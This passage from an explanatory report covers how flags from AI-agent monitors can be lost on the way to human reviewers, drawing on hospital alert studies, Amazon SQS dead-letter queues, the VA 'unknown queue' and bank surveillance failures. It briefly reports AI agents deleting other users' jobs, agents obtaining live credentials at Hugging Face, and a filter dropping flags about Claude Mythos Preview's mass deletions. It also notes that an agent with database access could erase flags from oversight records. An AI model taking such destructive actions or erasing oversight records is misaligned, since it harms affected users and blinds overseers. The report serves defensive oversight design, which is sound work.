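Receipts for the earlier stages are still useful for detecting faults quickly. A missing delivery receipt can reveal a fault within seconds and narrows down where it is, while a missing decision becomes suspicious only after the reviewer has had time to read the case.

### The two generals problem

The reviewer's answer also travels over a network and can get lost. Requiring a receipt for that answer does not solve this, because the new receipt can get lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem.

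Two generals are camped on opposite sides of a town. They win if they attack together, but either one loses if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a proposed time but will not attack without knowing that it arrived. The second sends a confirmation but will not attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, and so on.

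No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some exchange did, and take the shortest one. It must contain at least one message, because generals who have never communicated can't have agreed on a time. Whoever sends the last message can't tell whether it arrived, and so must attack in either case. The plan has to work even if the enemy captures the last messenger, so the recipient must also attack in either case. The generals could therefore leave out the last message and have a shorter exchange that still works, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

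Practical systems can work because their requirements are weaker than the generals'. A monitor and a reviewer don't have to act at the same moment. The operator needs every lost escalation to trigger an alarm, but can tolerate some alarms about escalations that arrived safely. Retries, duplicate removal and a deadline are enough to meet these requirements.

Suppose the network loses one message in ten in each direction, at random. The chance that an alert and its receipt both get through is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If the sender tries three times, the chance that it gets no receipt is 0.19³, or about 0.7%. The chance that none of the three copies reaches the reviewer's inbox is 0.1³, or 0.1%. So when three attempts bring no receipt, the alert has still arrived in about 85% of cases. If the sender raised an alarm every time this happened, most of the alarms would be false, and someone would have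 to make a phone call for each one.

If the paging service is down, all three attempts will fail, so later attempts should use another channel, such as a phone call through a different provider.

Retries also create duplicates. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a network can't remove duplicates that an application creates by repeating its own requests, because they look like separate messages. The monitor therefore needs to give each escalation an identification number and use the same number in every retry. The receiving software should discard a copy only when a case with that number already exists. If it discards every copy whose number it has already recorded, a crash after recording the number but before opening a case will cause it to discard the retry and lose the escalation.

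The deadline determines what happens if it is still unclear whether an escalation was handled. Under blocking approval, a lost answer leaves the agent waiting, which wastes time but does no damage. In after-the-fact review, the agent has already acted, so an escalation that is still unconfirmed at the deadline has to go to someone else.

### When the first person does not answer

An escalation timer passes a case to another person if the first doesn't respond within a set time. Suppose the operator's rules require a decision within an hour, and the monitor flags the deleted jobs at 2 a.m.

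| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The monitor raises the flag, and the one-hour timer starts |
| 02:01 | The system pages the first reviewer, whose phone confirms delivery |
| 02:06 | The first reviewer has not responded, so the system rings the phone |
| 02:15 | There is still no response, and the system pages the second reviewer |
| 02:18 | The second reviewer accepts the case, which starts a 20-minute timer for a decision |
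| 02:38 | The second reviewer cannot log in and has recorded no decision, so the system pages a third person |
| 02:41 | The third person accepts the case |
| 02:52 | The third person pauses the agent and records the decision and the reason |
| 03:00 | Without a decision, the system would have paused the agent by itself |

The main timer starts when the case is flagged, because a timer that started on delivery would never start if the page were lost. When a reviewer accepts the case, the search for a reviewer stops, but the main timer keeps running and another one starts. Without these timers, the case would have stayed with someone who had accepted it but couldn't log in. The last step happens without a person, as in the mechanism OpenAI plans for unanswered pages.

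If each of the three people answers 80% of pages in time, independently of the others, the chance that none answers in time is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three depend on a paging service that is down 1% of the time, the chance rises to about 1.8%. Adding a second service would then help more than adding a fourth person on the same service.

An hour may also be too long, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained live credentials in less than half that time. If an agent has that kind of access, the operator could pause it at the first missed response, at 02:06, and keep looking for a reviewer.

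### Alarms that confirm delivery

Manufacturers of hospital equipment follow a standard, IEC 60601-1-8, that makes several of these distinctions. It covers alarm systems, such as a bedside heart monitor that alerts a nurse elsewhere on the ward. An amendment by the IEC (2020), an international standards body for electrical equipment, defines three kinds of system.

| System | Does it confirm delivery? | Can the nurse reply? |
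|---|---|---|
| Distributed information system | No | Not required |
| Distributed alarm system | Yes, from each element to the next | Not required |
| Distributed alarm system with operator confirmation | Yes | Yes, by accepting or rejecting responsibility |

The medical standard requires a communications failure in a distributed alarm system to set off a technical alarm. A remote device in an information system that can't meet this requirement, such as a one-way pager, must carry a warning that staff must not rely on it to receive alarms. A chat channel into which a monitor posts flags works in much the same way, so the same warning would be accurate there, although the standard doesn't apply to it.

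The systems with operator confirmation come closest to the timeline above. If a nurse rejects responsibility, the system can redirect the alarm to somebody else. If the nurse neither accepts nor rejects within a set period, the system enters a state called "responsibility undefined". The amendment prohibits using this state to indicate a failed connection, which has its own alarm. Staff can therefore distinguish an unresponsive nurse from a failed connection and respond accordingly.

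The IEC also separates accepting responsibility for an alarm from silencing it. It calls an alarm "acknowledged" when someone has switched off the sound, possibly only for a few minutes. AI operators could usefully copy this separation, since pressing "acknowledge" on a pager often does both.

The standard has limits as a model. Its element-to-element confirmation resembles the hop-by-hop checks at M.I.T., which missed a fault inside a gateway. Operator confirmation goes further, but it shows only that a person has taken on the case, not that treatment followed.

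### Test results that doctors opened

Hospitals have measured how often alerts reach one stage but not the next. Much of this research comes from Hardeep Singh, a doctor at the Veterans Affairs (VA) medical center in Houston, where software alerts clinicians to abnormal test results.

*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) followed 1,196 alerts about critically abnormal images, such as a chest X-ray with a possible tumour. The software recorded whether anyone opened each alert within two weeks. A reviewer who did not know which alerts clinicians had opened then searched the patients' records for a response within four weeks. If the reviewer found none, the team phoned the clinician to ask about any unrecorded action.

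| | Alerts | Without timely follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 979 | 71 (7.3%) |
| Not opened | 217 | 21 (9.7%) |
| All | 1,196 | 92 (7.7%) |

The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. If the hospital had used missing "opened" receipts to search for neglected patients, it would have investigated 217 alerts to find 21 of them and overlooked the other 71. Of the 92 neglected results, 26 led to a new diagnosis, including 11 cancers.

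Unopened alerts did so little harm partly because clinicians had other ways to learn of a result, such as reading the report when the patient came in. The earlier *Communication outcomes of critical imaging results* found the same pattern. Clinicians failed to acknowledge 368 of 1,017 alerts, but only 45 of those results were lost to follow-up. A flagged transcript rarely has a second route to a reviewer, so an unopened escalation is more worrying than an unopened alert in these clinics. The failures after opening apply more directly to AI oversight because they depend on what people do with a case once they have it.

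The researchers phoned clinicians about the 92 neglected results and encouraged them to act. Even so, a week later the clinicians had taken the appropriate action in only 46 cases.

When an alert went to two people instead of one, the odds that nobody opened it and the odds that nobody followed it up in time were both about twice as high. Singh and colleagues suggest that each recipient may have left the matter to the other, and seven of the clinicians they phoned volunteered that somebody else was responsible. The comparison is imperfect because the software alerted a second person only when someone other than the patient's regular doctor had ordered the test. Still, it is a reason to pass an escalation from one named person to the next instead of paging all three at once. Uncertainty about who is responsible has also persisted. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital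 Discharge*, a survey published in February 2026, found that only 12% of paediatric hospital doctors and 8% of trainees said it was always or often clear who should follow up results that arrive after a patient goes home.

A receipt can also come from the wrong person. Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, investigated why so many positive results from a bowel cancer screening test got no response. Patients often returned their test cards to the laboratory without a doctor's order in the computer, so laboratory staff entered someone from the laboratory as the ordering clinician to get the software to process the result. The software should also have alerted the patient's regular doctor, but a configuration error left the doctor off the list. Over a third of positive results never reached the doctor. A delivery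 receipt would have looked normal, because each result reached someone in the laboratory, who didn't know that the doctor hadn't received a copy.

Before the hospital corrected the setting, 29.9% of these misdirected results had no timely follow-up, compared with 4.5% of the others. Afterwards the rate fell to 5.4%. The researchers could not establish how long the error had existed, but they found no patient in the study whose cancer diagnosis it had delayed. They discovered the error by tracing alerts back from patients without follow-up. An operator could catch a similar error sooner if each receipt named the recipient and the software checked that name against the person the rules require.

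The overall rate of missed results is harder to establish. Dark Daily's *Electronic Health Record Systems Plagued by Issue of ‘Alert Overload’* (2013) reports a survey by Singh's team in which 29.8% of primary care doctors said they had overlooked results from the alert system at least once. According to I.M. Matters (2013), the survey ran in the VA system from June to November 2010 and asked about the past year. Doctors can report only the misses they later discovered, so the true share may be higher.

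A systematic review by Joanne Callen and colleagues covered 19 studies of outpatients. The share of imaging reports without follow-up ranged from 1% (*Doctors failing to follow up test results*, a release from Callen's university, UNSW) to 36% (Fierce Healthcare's *Docs often don't follow up on radiology reports*). For laboratory tests, the range was 6.8% to 62%. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* traces the 62% to a study of abnormal glucose screening, and attributes the spread partly to differences in what each study counted as follow-up. The review therefore supports the claim that results go missing in many places, but an average of its figures would mean little.

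### Acknowledging without reading

If people click alerts away unread, asking for more receipts may only produce more clicks. The newest hospital data give this objection some support. *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 53,639 potentially life-threatening laboratory results from a large Chinese hospital in 2023. Staff acknowledged 94.6% of them within 15 minutes. The median time was 35 seconds and the shortest was one second.

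An acknowledgement after one second confirms little more than a click. A nurse may be able to take in a dangerous potassium level in 35 seconds because it is a single number, but that is too little time to read the transcript of an agent's session. He and colleagues did not measure what staff did next, and note that their figures support no conclusion about patient safety. They also included only records with an acknowledgement time, which excluded any result that nobody acknowledged, so the 94.6% figure can't be used to detect silent losses. A dashboard of average response times has the same flaw if it leaves out cases without a response.

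A high volume of alerts makes careless clicking more likely. The systematic review *Communicating blood test results in primary care* (2025) found that clinicians thought there were too many alerts and complained that the software did not separate them by urgency. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* describes focus groups with 44 staff at two VA sites, where clinicians believed that many of their alerts were unnecessary. Clinicians do not seem to oppose receipts themselves. In the survey for *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays*, clinicians rated electronic verification that someone had reviewed a result as the second most helpful proposed change, just behind a standard procedure for results that arrive while a clinician is away.

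The best reply to the objection is to ask for a receipt that is hard to write without reading the transcript. The pipeline could require a reviewer of the deleted jobs to enter a decision, a reason and the evidence for it: "Paused the agent. It deleted 312 jobs belonging to four other users, and the engineer had asked it only to free up space." This would be hard to write without opening the transcript, whereas "reviewed, no issue" fits any case. A second reviewer can also check the reason against the transcript, which would help to find wrong dismissals like those of Anthropic's flawed training environments.

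At three minutes each, written reasons for 50 cases a week would take two and a half hours, which a small team can manage. A thousand unfiltered flags would take 50 hours, and the reviewers would soon start pasting in stock phrases or having an AI model draft the text. None of the hospital studies above tested whether requiring a reason improves follow-up, so the case for requiring one rests mostly on the end-to-end argument. An operator would still need to test reviewers' attention directly, for instance with planted cases.

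The same requirement can apply to a second-stage filter, which makes far more decisions than the reviewers do. For each flag it discards, the filter could return a receipt listing the rule it applied and the version of its instructions. If Anthropic's filter had done this for the two mass deletions by Claude Mythos Preview, staff could have searched for every other flag it had discarded under the same rule.

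## Dead-letter queues

A dead-letter queue stores messages that software could not deliver or process, such as GitLab's rejected backup warnings, so that they aren't lost and the operator can count them. The count should normally be zero, so a single message justifies an alarm, and the operator doesn't need to estimate how many flags to expect in a typical week.

### From a failed delivery to a replay

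Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs a widely used message queue called Simple Queue Service (SQS). The main guide to its holding queues is AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS*. Suppose the monitor flags the agent that deleted other people's cluster jobs, and the agent's transcript contains a character that crashes the reviewers' case tool.

1. The case tool takes the flag from SQS, which adds one to a count of how often it has handed out this message.
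2. The tool crashes before it opens a case. SQS receives no acknowledgement, so it offers the flag again.
3. The tool crashes on every attempt until the count passes a limit. The operator can set this limit, and the default is 10, according to AWS re:Post's *Why are my Amazon SQS messages unexpectedly sent to a DLQ?*
4. SQS moves the flag to the dead-letter queue.
5. An engineer reads the message and the tool's logs, finds the character and repairs the tool.
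6. The engineer replays the flag. SQS moves it back to the original queue, and this time the tool opens a case.

None of this happens unless the operator has created the second queue and attached it to the first. AWS calls the replay a redrive. *Learn how to configure a dead-letter queue redrive in Amazon SQS* explains that the engineer can also send the messages to a different queue and limit the speed of the redrive. Limiting the speed helps if several hundred flags would otherwise reach the reviewers at once.

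The retry limit is a compromise. With a limit of one, a valid flag goes to the dead-letter queue if the case tool restarts at the wrong moment. A high limit delays the transfer of flags that keep failing. If SQS hides the message for five minutes after each attempt, ten failed attempts take 50 minutes. An operator whose rules require a decision within an hour then has ten minutes left, compared with 45 under a limit of three.

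Notifications can take much longer to fail. When the receiving end has a fault, Amazon's notification service retries emails, text messages and phone alerts 50 times over six hours, according to AWS's *Amazon SNS dead-letter queues*. A page with a one-hour deadline could therefore enter a dead-letter queue five hours after the deadline, so the operator still needs an escalation timer. The operator also has to attach a dead-letter queue to each recipient's subscription separately. Until someone does this for a new reviewer, no queue will store failed pages to that person's phone.

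A poison pill is a message that a program can receive but never process. In an oversight pipeline, poison pills are unlikely to be a random sample of flags, because very long sessions and sessions with strange output are more likely to break a case tool. Those sessions are probably also more likely to contain something a reviewer should see.

### Expired messages and a count that stays at zero

When SQS moves a message from a standard queue to a dead-letter queue, it still measures the message's age from when the message entered the original queue. In AWS's example, a message spends one day in the original queue and then moves to a dead-letter queue with a four-day retention period, so SQS deletes it after three more days. For FIFO queues, which keep messages in strict order, the move resets the message's age to zero.

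Suppose both queues are standard and keep messages for four days. The case tool stops at 6 p.m. on Friday, just as a flag arrives. An engineer restarts the tool at 6 p.m. on Monday, but it crashes on this flag, and by 7 p.m. SQS has moved the flag to the dead-letter queue. SQS deletes the flag at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, so anyone who checks the dead-letter queue on Wednesday morning finds it empty.

An alarm on the message's age might not have helped, because SQS measures age in a dead-letter queue from when the message was moved there. That age would have reached only 23 hours, so an alarm set at 24 hours would never have gone off. AWS recommends giving the dead-letter queue a longer retention period than the original queue, and allows up to 14 days.

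If the tool had stayed off until Tuesday evening, the flag would have expired without entering the dead-letter queue. SQS moves messages there based on the number of delivery attempts, and there are none while the tool is off. A reply on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, confirms that the age limit is unrelated to the dead-letter queue.

The SQS metric NumberOfMessagesSent can also mislead. According to AWS's *Available CloudWatch metrics for Amazon SQS*, it counts messages that somebody sends to a dead-letter queue by hand but not those that SQS moves there after failed deliveries. AWS's *Creating CloudWatch alarms for Amazon SQS metrics* uses this metric in its general example of an alarm, which sends an email when more than 100 messages enter a queue in an hour. An engineer might copy that alarm to a dead-letter queue, lower the threshold to a single message, and test it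 by sending one by hand. The alarm would pass this test but would not go off when SQS moved failed messages to the queue.

AWS warns that each viewing of a message in its web console counts as a delivery attempt, so an engineer who repeatedly checks a waiting flag can send it to the dead-letter queue.

### Alarms and an owner

AWS's *Creating alarms for dead-letter queues using Amazon CloudWatch* recommends setting an alarm on ApproximateNumberOfMessagesVisible, the number of messages waiting in the queue. An oversight pipeline needs at least two more alarms.

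| Measure | When to raise an alarm | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Messages waiting in the dead-letter queue | At the first message | The alarm can't go off again until someone empties the queue |
| Age of the oldest message in the dead-letter queue | When it exceeds the time the owner has to respond | The age runs from the transfer, not from the flag |
| Age of the oldest message in the original queue | Well before the review deadline | SQS can leave out messages that have failed three or more times |

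When the case tool stops, the dead-letter queue stays empty, but the messages in the original queue grow older. A flag that keeps crashing the tool may not raise the message age reported for the original queue. AWS explains that, if the retry limit is above three, SQS moves such a message to the back of the queue after three attempts and reports the age of the next one instead. The flag then shows up only after SQS moves it to the dead-letter queue.

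The limitation in the first row is easy to overlook. If a team routinely leaves twenty known bad messages in the dead-letter queue, the alarm stays on and nobody notices the twenty-first. The team therefore has to empty the queue each time.

An alarm also needs someone to answer it, and no one reads a dead-letter queue as part of their usual work. Reviewers work from their case list, which the flag never reached. The engineers who run the monitor have confirmation that the queue stored the flag, and those who run the queue see it working as designed, so neither group has a reason to investigate. The operator should name one person to own the dead-letter queue, with a deputy for absences. The owner needs permission to read and replay the messages, and the authority to ask a reviewer to look at an urgent flag before the tool is repaired.

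### Losses that leave the queue empty

A dead-letter queue catches only those messages that entered the original queue and then failed in a way the software could detect. It misses several other kinds of loss:

- A filter or a setting drops the flag before anything sends it to the queue, as Anthropic's second stage did with the two mass deletions.
- The monitor's code tries to send the flag, gets an error and carries on.
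- The receiving program confirms the message before processing it, and then fails, as can happen with OpenAI's alerts to outside developers.
- The queue delivers the flag to the wrong recipient, who accepts it, as happened with the misdirected cancer screening results.
- No program collects the flag, and it expires.

An operator can detect many of these losses by comparing the number of flags raised with the number reviewed.

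Programmers say that code swallows an error when it receives one and carries on. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) measured how much damage such code does, using a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five systems for storing and processing data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. Two people investigated each failure separately before agreeing on a cause. Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost their normal access or their data.

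Code that mishandled a minor error the software had explicitly signalled caused 92% of these 48 failures, but only 25% of the other 150.

| What went wrong in the catastrophic failures | Share |
|---|---|
| The code ignored the error, or only wrote it to a log | 25% |
| The code shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
| The programmer had left a note to finish the code later | 2% |
| The code was wrong in a way that any test of it would have exposed | 23% |
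| The code failed in a complex situation that was hard to foresee | 34% |
| The failure had another cause | 8% |

The first four rows add up to 58%, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that simple tests or code reviews could have caught all of these faults. In one case, HBase was splitting a table that had grown too large. The file system returned an error after HBase had removed the record of the old table but before it had created the new ones. The code only logged "split failed", so users lost data. Developers fixed it by making the code retry.

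The code that sends a flag to a queue can fail in the same way. Suppose the queue rejects the flag because a password has expired. If the code only logs the error, the monitor moves on to the next transcript and the dead-letter queue stays empty. The log entry is unlikely to help. In the study, developers had logged all but one of the errors they ignored, but when the researchers reproduced 73 failures in minimal test set-ups, the median failure produced 824 log messages.

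Yuan and colleagues also wrote a program, Aspirator, that searches code for these simple mistakes. It took less than 15 seconds on each of nine systems and found 121 bugs and 379 questionable practices, with 115 false alarms. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 cases the researchers reported. The researchers also ran Aspirator on its own code and found five empty error handlers. An operator could run a similar search on the code that carries flags, then make a test queue reject a flag to check whether anyone is alerted.

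The 25% in the table represents 12 failures, so the true share could plausibly be between about 15% and 40%. The sample also leaves out the many errors that code handles correctly. It contains only failures that users noticed and reported, whereas a swallowed flag has no users to report it.

### The unknown queue

A dead-letter queue with no owner caused problems for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) after its hospital in Spokane, Washington, switched to a new electronic records system on October 24, 2020. Doctors use the system, made by Cerner (which Oracle later bought), to order scans, tests and follow-up appointments.

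The VA inspector general's report *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022) describes how orders went missing. Doctors had to choose a location for each order from a menu that included locations the software had not matched to that kind of order. If a doctor picked one of these, the system accepted the order, showed it as successful and put it in a list called the unknown queue, so the clinic never received it. Nobody had told the hospital's staff that this queue existed, and they could not see it.

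By the end of June 2021, more than 11,000 orders had gone to the queue, 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services. Patients gave the first clue when they asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported lost orders, and the next day Cerner's service desk found over 2,000 of them.

Even after the hospital found the queue, it relied on a Cerner employee to send staff a daily list of the orders in it. Staff then cancelled and re-entered each order by hand. VA could not produce the list itself until March 2022.

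A clinical review that VA began in June 2021 covered 1,286 orders and identified 149 adverse events: 2 major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist had ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, but nobody scheduled it. Six weeks after the first visit, the patient called a crisis line, described a plan to use a razor, and then spent time in a psychiatric ward. In a case that VA classed as minor, a patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for treatment and education. The events amount to about 12% of the reviewed orders, but VA may not have chosen those orders at random, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

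VA's deputy secretary disputed parts of the report, arguing that the queue was a deliberate failsafe for faulty orders, that VA and Cerner shared the blame for not monitoring it, and that the radiology orders came from walk-in patients and should not count as unfilled. The inspector general replied that staff had to deal with each of those orders anyway. The queue did work as Cerner had designed it, so the software had no fault to report while orders piled up.

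Cerner produced a document stating that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that leader and the leader's supervisor told the inspectors they had not heard of it before the switch. Either way, the people who placed and received the orders didn't know about the queue.

Cerner removed the unmatched locations from the menu in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022, but orders kept arriving in the queue. The inspectors found 206 on May 16, 2022, and 522 on June 23, across six medical centers. On June 23, a VA official also told them that the queue held 28 orders on average. According to the deputy secretary, that average was for the Spokane hospital alone, which had five orders in the queue that day. If both counts are right, about 517 orders were waiting at hospitals with less practice than Spokane.

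The report attributes the remaining orders partly to gaps in the manual procedure and partly to the technical fixes, which a VA leader had told Oracle Cerner were inadequate. Each hospital that adopted the system also had to assign its own staff to watch the queue. In *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, Case (2022) told Congress that hundreds of orders remained in July and that Oracle Cerner had confirmed that more technical updates were needed. In February 2023, VA OIG closed its recommendation to evaluate the queue, marking it as implemented. It had already closed its other recommendation, to review why Cerner never told VA about the queue, as not implemented.

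VA's older records system handled the problem better because it immediately warned the doctor about an invalid order and blocked the doctor from signing it. A monitor can't correct a wrong address as a doctor can, but its operator can get a similar early warning by having the software check at every startup that each category of flag has a working destination.

### Letters that nobody had signed

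At Newcastle Hospitals in England, letters to patients' family doctors went unsent for up to five years without any delivery failing. When one member of staff drafted a letter, a second clinician had to sign it off. The Independent's *Hospital trust blames IT error for losing 24,000 doctors’ letters* reports that letters without a correct sign-off went into a consultant's document folder and stayed there. According to LBC, few staff knew the folder existed.

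Pulse's *Hospital trust fails to send 24,000 electronic patient documents to GPs* reports that some staff noticed delays and raised concerns with the health regulator after it inspected the hospitals in 2023. The regulator contacted the trust, Newcastle Hospitals, which found the documents in September and began to review 24,000 of them. The trust said these made up less than 0.3% of all patient contacts.

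Despite the newspaper's headline, the trust's chief operating officer told its board that the problem was procedural, not digital. Newcastle Hospitals' *Public Trust Board of Directors’ Meeting* (2023) also records that later letters had already replaced some of the unsent ones, and that clinicians inside the trust could read all of them. The trust was still investigating at the time whether the delays had harmed anyone.

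A dead-letter queue would have stayed empty, because the software was waiting for a signature and had not tried to send anything. An alarm on the age of the oldest unsigned letter could have gone off within weeks. Oversight pipelines have the same weakness wherever someone must release a flag before it moves on, such as when a junior reviewer has to confirm a case before a senior one sees it.

The family doctors could not easily notice the gap either. Smith and Evans (2024), in *Clinical correspondence failures between point of care*, told the regional health board that recipients often don't know when to expect a document, so they raise no concern when it fails to arrive. They estimated that 99.9% of about 15 million items a year reach family doctors in the region, so about 15,000 do not. They extrapolated from a single practice, so the estimate is rough, but it shows why an operator should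 set alarms on the number of lost items rather than the percentage.

The trust decided to mark each late letter with an apology and a warning that it might arrive out of sequence. Replayed escalations need a similar label showing when the flag was first raised. Otherwise, a reviewer may mistake a four-day-old flag for a new one and spend the first hour investigating an agent that finished long ago, while the last backup of the deleted files expires.

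### Does the silence only move?

One objection to dead-letter queues is that people may ignore the queue just as they ignored the original flags, so escalations would still be lost silently. The early months in Spokane support this objection. One VA leader compared the unknown queue to a post office stuffing "undeliverable mail behind a bush".

According to the deputy secretary, the Spokane queue held an average of 1,221 orders in December 2020 and 28 in May 2022, by which time the hospital had assigned people to check it every day. Some of the drop must be due to the corrected menu, and the figures come from Cerner, which had an interest in showing progress. But when a VA leader asked hospitals in the region whether to abolish the queue, they firmly refused and said that it made patients safer. VA then wanted one person and two backups to watch the queue at each new site.

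Although the queue was neglected, it had kept the first 2,000 orders, so staff could re-enter them. An SQS queue keeps messages for at most 14 days.

The objection is harder to answer for the alarm, which is itself a message that can get lost. If the alarm travels through the same mail server or paging service as the escalations, one fault can block both. A second dead-letter queue for lost alarms would have the same problem. The chain has to end in a check that doesn't depend on a message arriving, such as an alarm that sounds when a regular signal stops, or an owner who opens the queue every morning.

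A daily check takes little time if the queue is nearly empty. In Spokane, staff spent an estimated 165 hours watching and clearing the queue between November 2021 and early May 2022, or about 54 minutes a day, presumably mostly repairing orders. The owner of an escalation queue should also test the alarm occasionally by putting a deliberately broken flag into the original queue and letting it fail. Sending a message straight to the dead-letter queue would not test the automatic transfer.

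## Reconciliation: comparing flags raised with flags reviewed

Reconciliation can find losses that leave the dead-letter queue empty. It compares records from the two ends of the pipeline, the way an accountant checks a company's cash book against its bank statement.

Every flag ends up in one of four groups:

flags raised = reviewed + pending + deliberately discarded + lost.

The operator can't count lost flags directly, because nothing records them. It can count everything else and subtract:

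lost = raised − reviewed − pending − discarded.

The subtraction works only if each count comes from its own record. If a dashboard lists every flag without a decision as pending, it counts lost flags as pending too, and the number of lost flags always comes out as zero. "Pending" has to mean a case that is waiting in the queue or on the reviewers' list. The filter also has to record each flag it discards. If the operator assumes that the filter discarded whatever the reviewers didn't receive, the equation balances however many flags go missing.

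### What the counts need

Totals can match by accident. If the queue loses 12 flags and delivers 12 others twice, the reviewers receive the right number. Giving each flag a unique number exposes both errors and shows staff which flags to look for. If a monitor numbers its flags consecutively, the reviewers' software can also find a gap without access to the monitor's records, because a list that goes from 4,018 to 4,020 is missing 4,019. This method can't detect the loss of the newest flags. If the channel breaks just after 4,020, the list looks complete, so the monitor also has to publish its latest number at regular intervals by another route.

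The monitor should write its record of a flag before sending the flag. Then, if it crashes while sending, its record will have no match at the review end, and someone can send the flag again. If the monitor sent the flag first, the same crash would leave no trace of it at either end.

A separate system should keep the monitor's count. When the monitor and the case tool share a database, one mistaken deletion can remove a flag from both counts. An agent with access to that database could do the same.

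Pending flags need a time limit. If the rules require a decision within a day, a flag that has been pending for three days should count as lost until someone finds it.

The operator also has to follow the same flags from start to finish. Monday's reviews include some of Friday's flags, so the number of flags raised on Monday can differ from the number reviewed even when nothing is missing. The operator can avoid this problem by taking all the flags from one week and looking up where each one is now. A monthly comparison finds a lost flag about two weeks late on average, which is too late to help if an agent is still running. Software can easily compare the lists every few minutes.

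### Ten thousand flags

Suppose an operator's monitors raise 10,000 flags in a month.

| Group | Flags | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | 10,000 | The monitors' log |
| Discarded | 9,500 | The second-stage filter's log |
| Reviewed | 470 | Decisions in the case tool |
| Pending | 18 | Open cases in the case tool |
| Unexplained | 12 | Subtraction |

The 12 unexplained flags are 0.12% of those raised, but 2.4% of the 500 that the filter passed on for a person to read. Some may be harmless, such as test flags that an engineer deleted, and staff can check by looking up the 12 flag numbers. If all 12 came from one monitor within twenty minutes, the likely cause is a brief fault in its connection. If five of the 18 pending flags have passed their time limit, staff have 17 to trace instead of 12.

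The equation counts all 9,500 discarded flags as accounted for, whether or not the filter was right to discard them. The only way to check the filter is to have people read some of the discards. Suppose they read 300, chosen at random, and find that the filter was right every time. If a share *p* of all the discards were wrong, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% for *p* = 1% and lower for higher error rates. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the discards were wrong.

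Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. After *n* random checks without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. One per cent of 9,500 is 95, so even if the sample contains no errors, the discards could contain up to 95 flags that a person should have seen, eight times the number of unexplained flags.

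| Discards read, none wrong | Upper limit on the error rate | Upper limit on wrong discards | Reading time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 475 | 3 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 95 | 15 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 29 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 150 hours |

The limits in the last two rows are slightly too high, because samples of that size include a sizable share of the pile. Even so, reviewers would have to read more than 2,000 discards to bring the limit down to 12. A single wrong discard among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, or 150 flags.

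A random sample can easily miss a rare kind of error. Suppose one of the filter's rules applied to only 20 of the 9,500 flags and was wrong about all of them, as may have happened with the mass deletions that Anthropic's filter dropped. A sample of 300 would miss all 20 more than half the time. If the filter records which rule it used for each discard, staff can read a few discards from every rule. Reading one is enough to expose a rule that is always wrong, and reading five gives a 97% chance of exposing a rule that is wrong half the time.

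The limits also assume that readers make no mistakes. A reader who knows that the filter discarded a flag may be inclined to agree with the filter, so the operator should mix the sampled discards, unlabeled, into the ordinary case list.

### Banks that compared the wrong lists, or none

Banks run similar pipelines. Their software checks trades and payments and raises alerts about possible crimes. Staff review the alerts and report suspicious activity to the authorities. When these systems fail, regulators often publish the details.

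JPMorgan used reconciliation, but not where it was needed. *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024), an order from the CFTC, the US futures regulator, describes software meant to check orders for signs of market manipulation. Because of faulty settings, the software did not receive complete data from at least 30 trading venues, in some cases starting in 2014 or earlier. On one US exchange, it missed billions of order messages between 2014 and 2021, more than 99% of the total. Most came from three algorithmic trading firms that traded through JPMorgan.

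Every quarter, JPMorgan compared some of its trading data with what its surveillance software had received. It left out data that came directly from exchanges because it regarded that data as a "golden source" that needed no testing. The fault was in the connection between the exchanges and the firm's software, and the exchanges' own data may well have been perfect. Staff discovered the gaps in June 2021 while connecting a new exchange. Nine months earlier, when settling charges of market manipulation, the firm had told the CFTC that its systems monitored trades on more than 40 exchanges.

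The CFTC set a penalty of $200 million and credited half of it against payments to other regulators. The OCC (2024), which supervises national banks, fined JPMorgan's banking arm $250 million over the same surveillance programme. The OCC ended its order against the bank on March 30, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Clears JPMorgan Chase After Trade Surveillance Program Upgrade*.

Metro Bank in Britain had no such comparison. In June 2016 it began monitoring customers' transactions automatically. If a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the data feed left out the account's record, and the monitoring software rejected the customer's transactions until the record was next updated. The error affected about 166,000 accounts and more than 46.5 million transactions over roughly three years, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's final notice (FCA, 2024).

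Junior staff raised concerns about unmonitored data in 2017 and 2018, according to the FCA's announcement of the fine. The bank did not install a fix until July 2019. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, in *Recent FCA financial crime enforcement actions*, notes that the bank never reconciled its data store with the monitoring software. Doing so would have shown how many transactions were missing, and managers would have found that count harder to set aside than the junior employees' suspicion.

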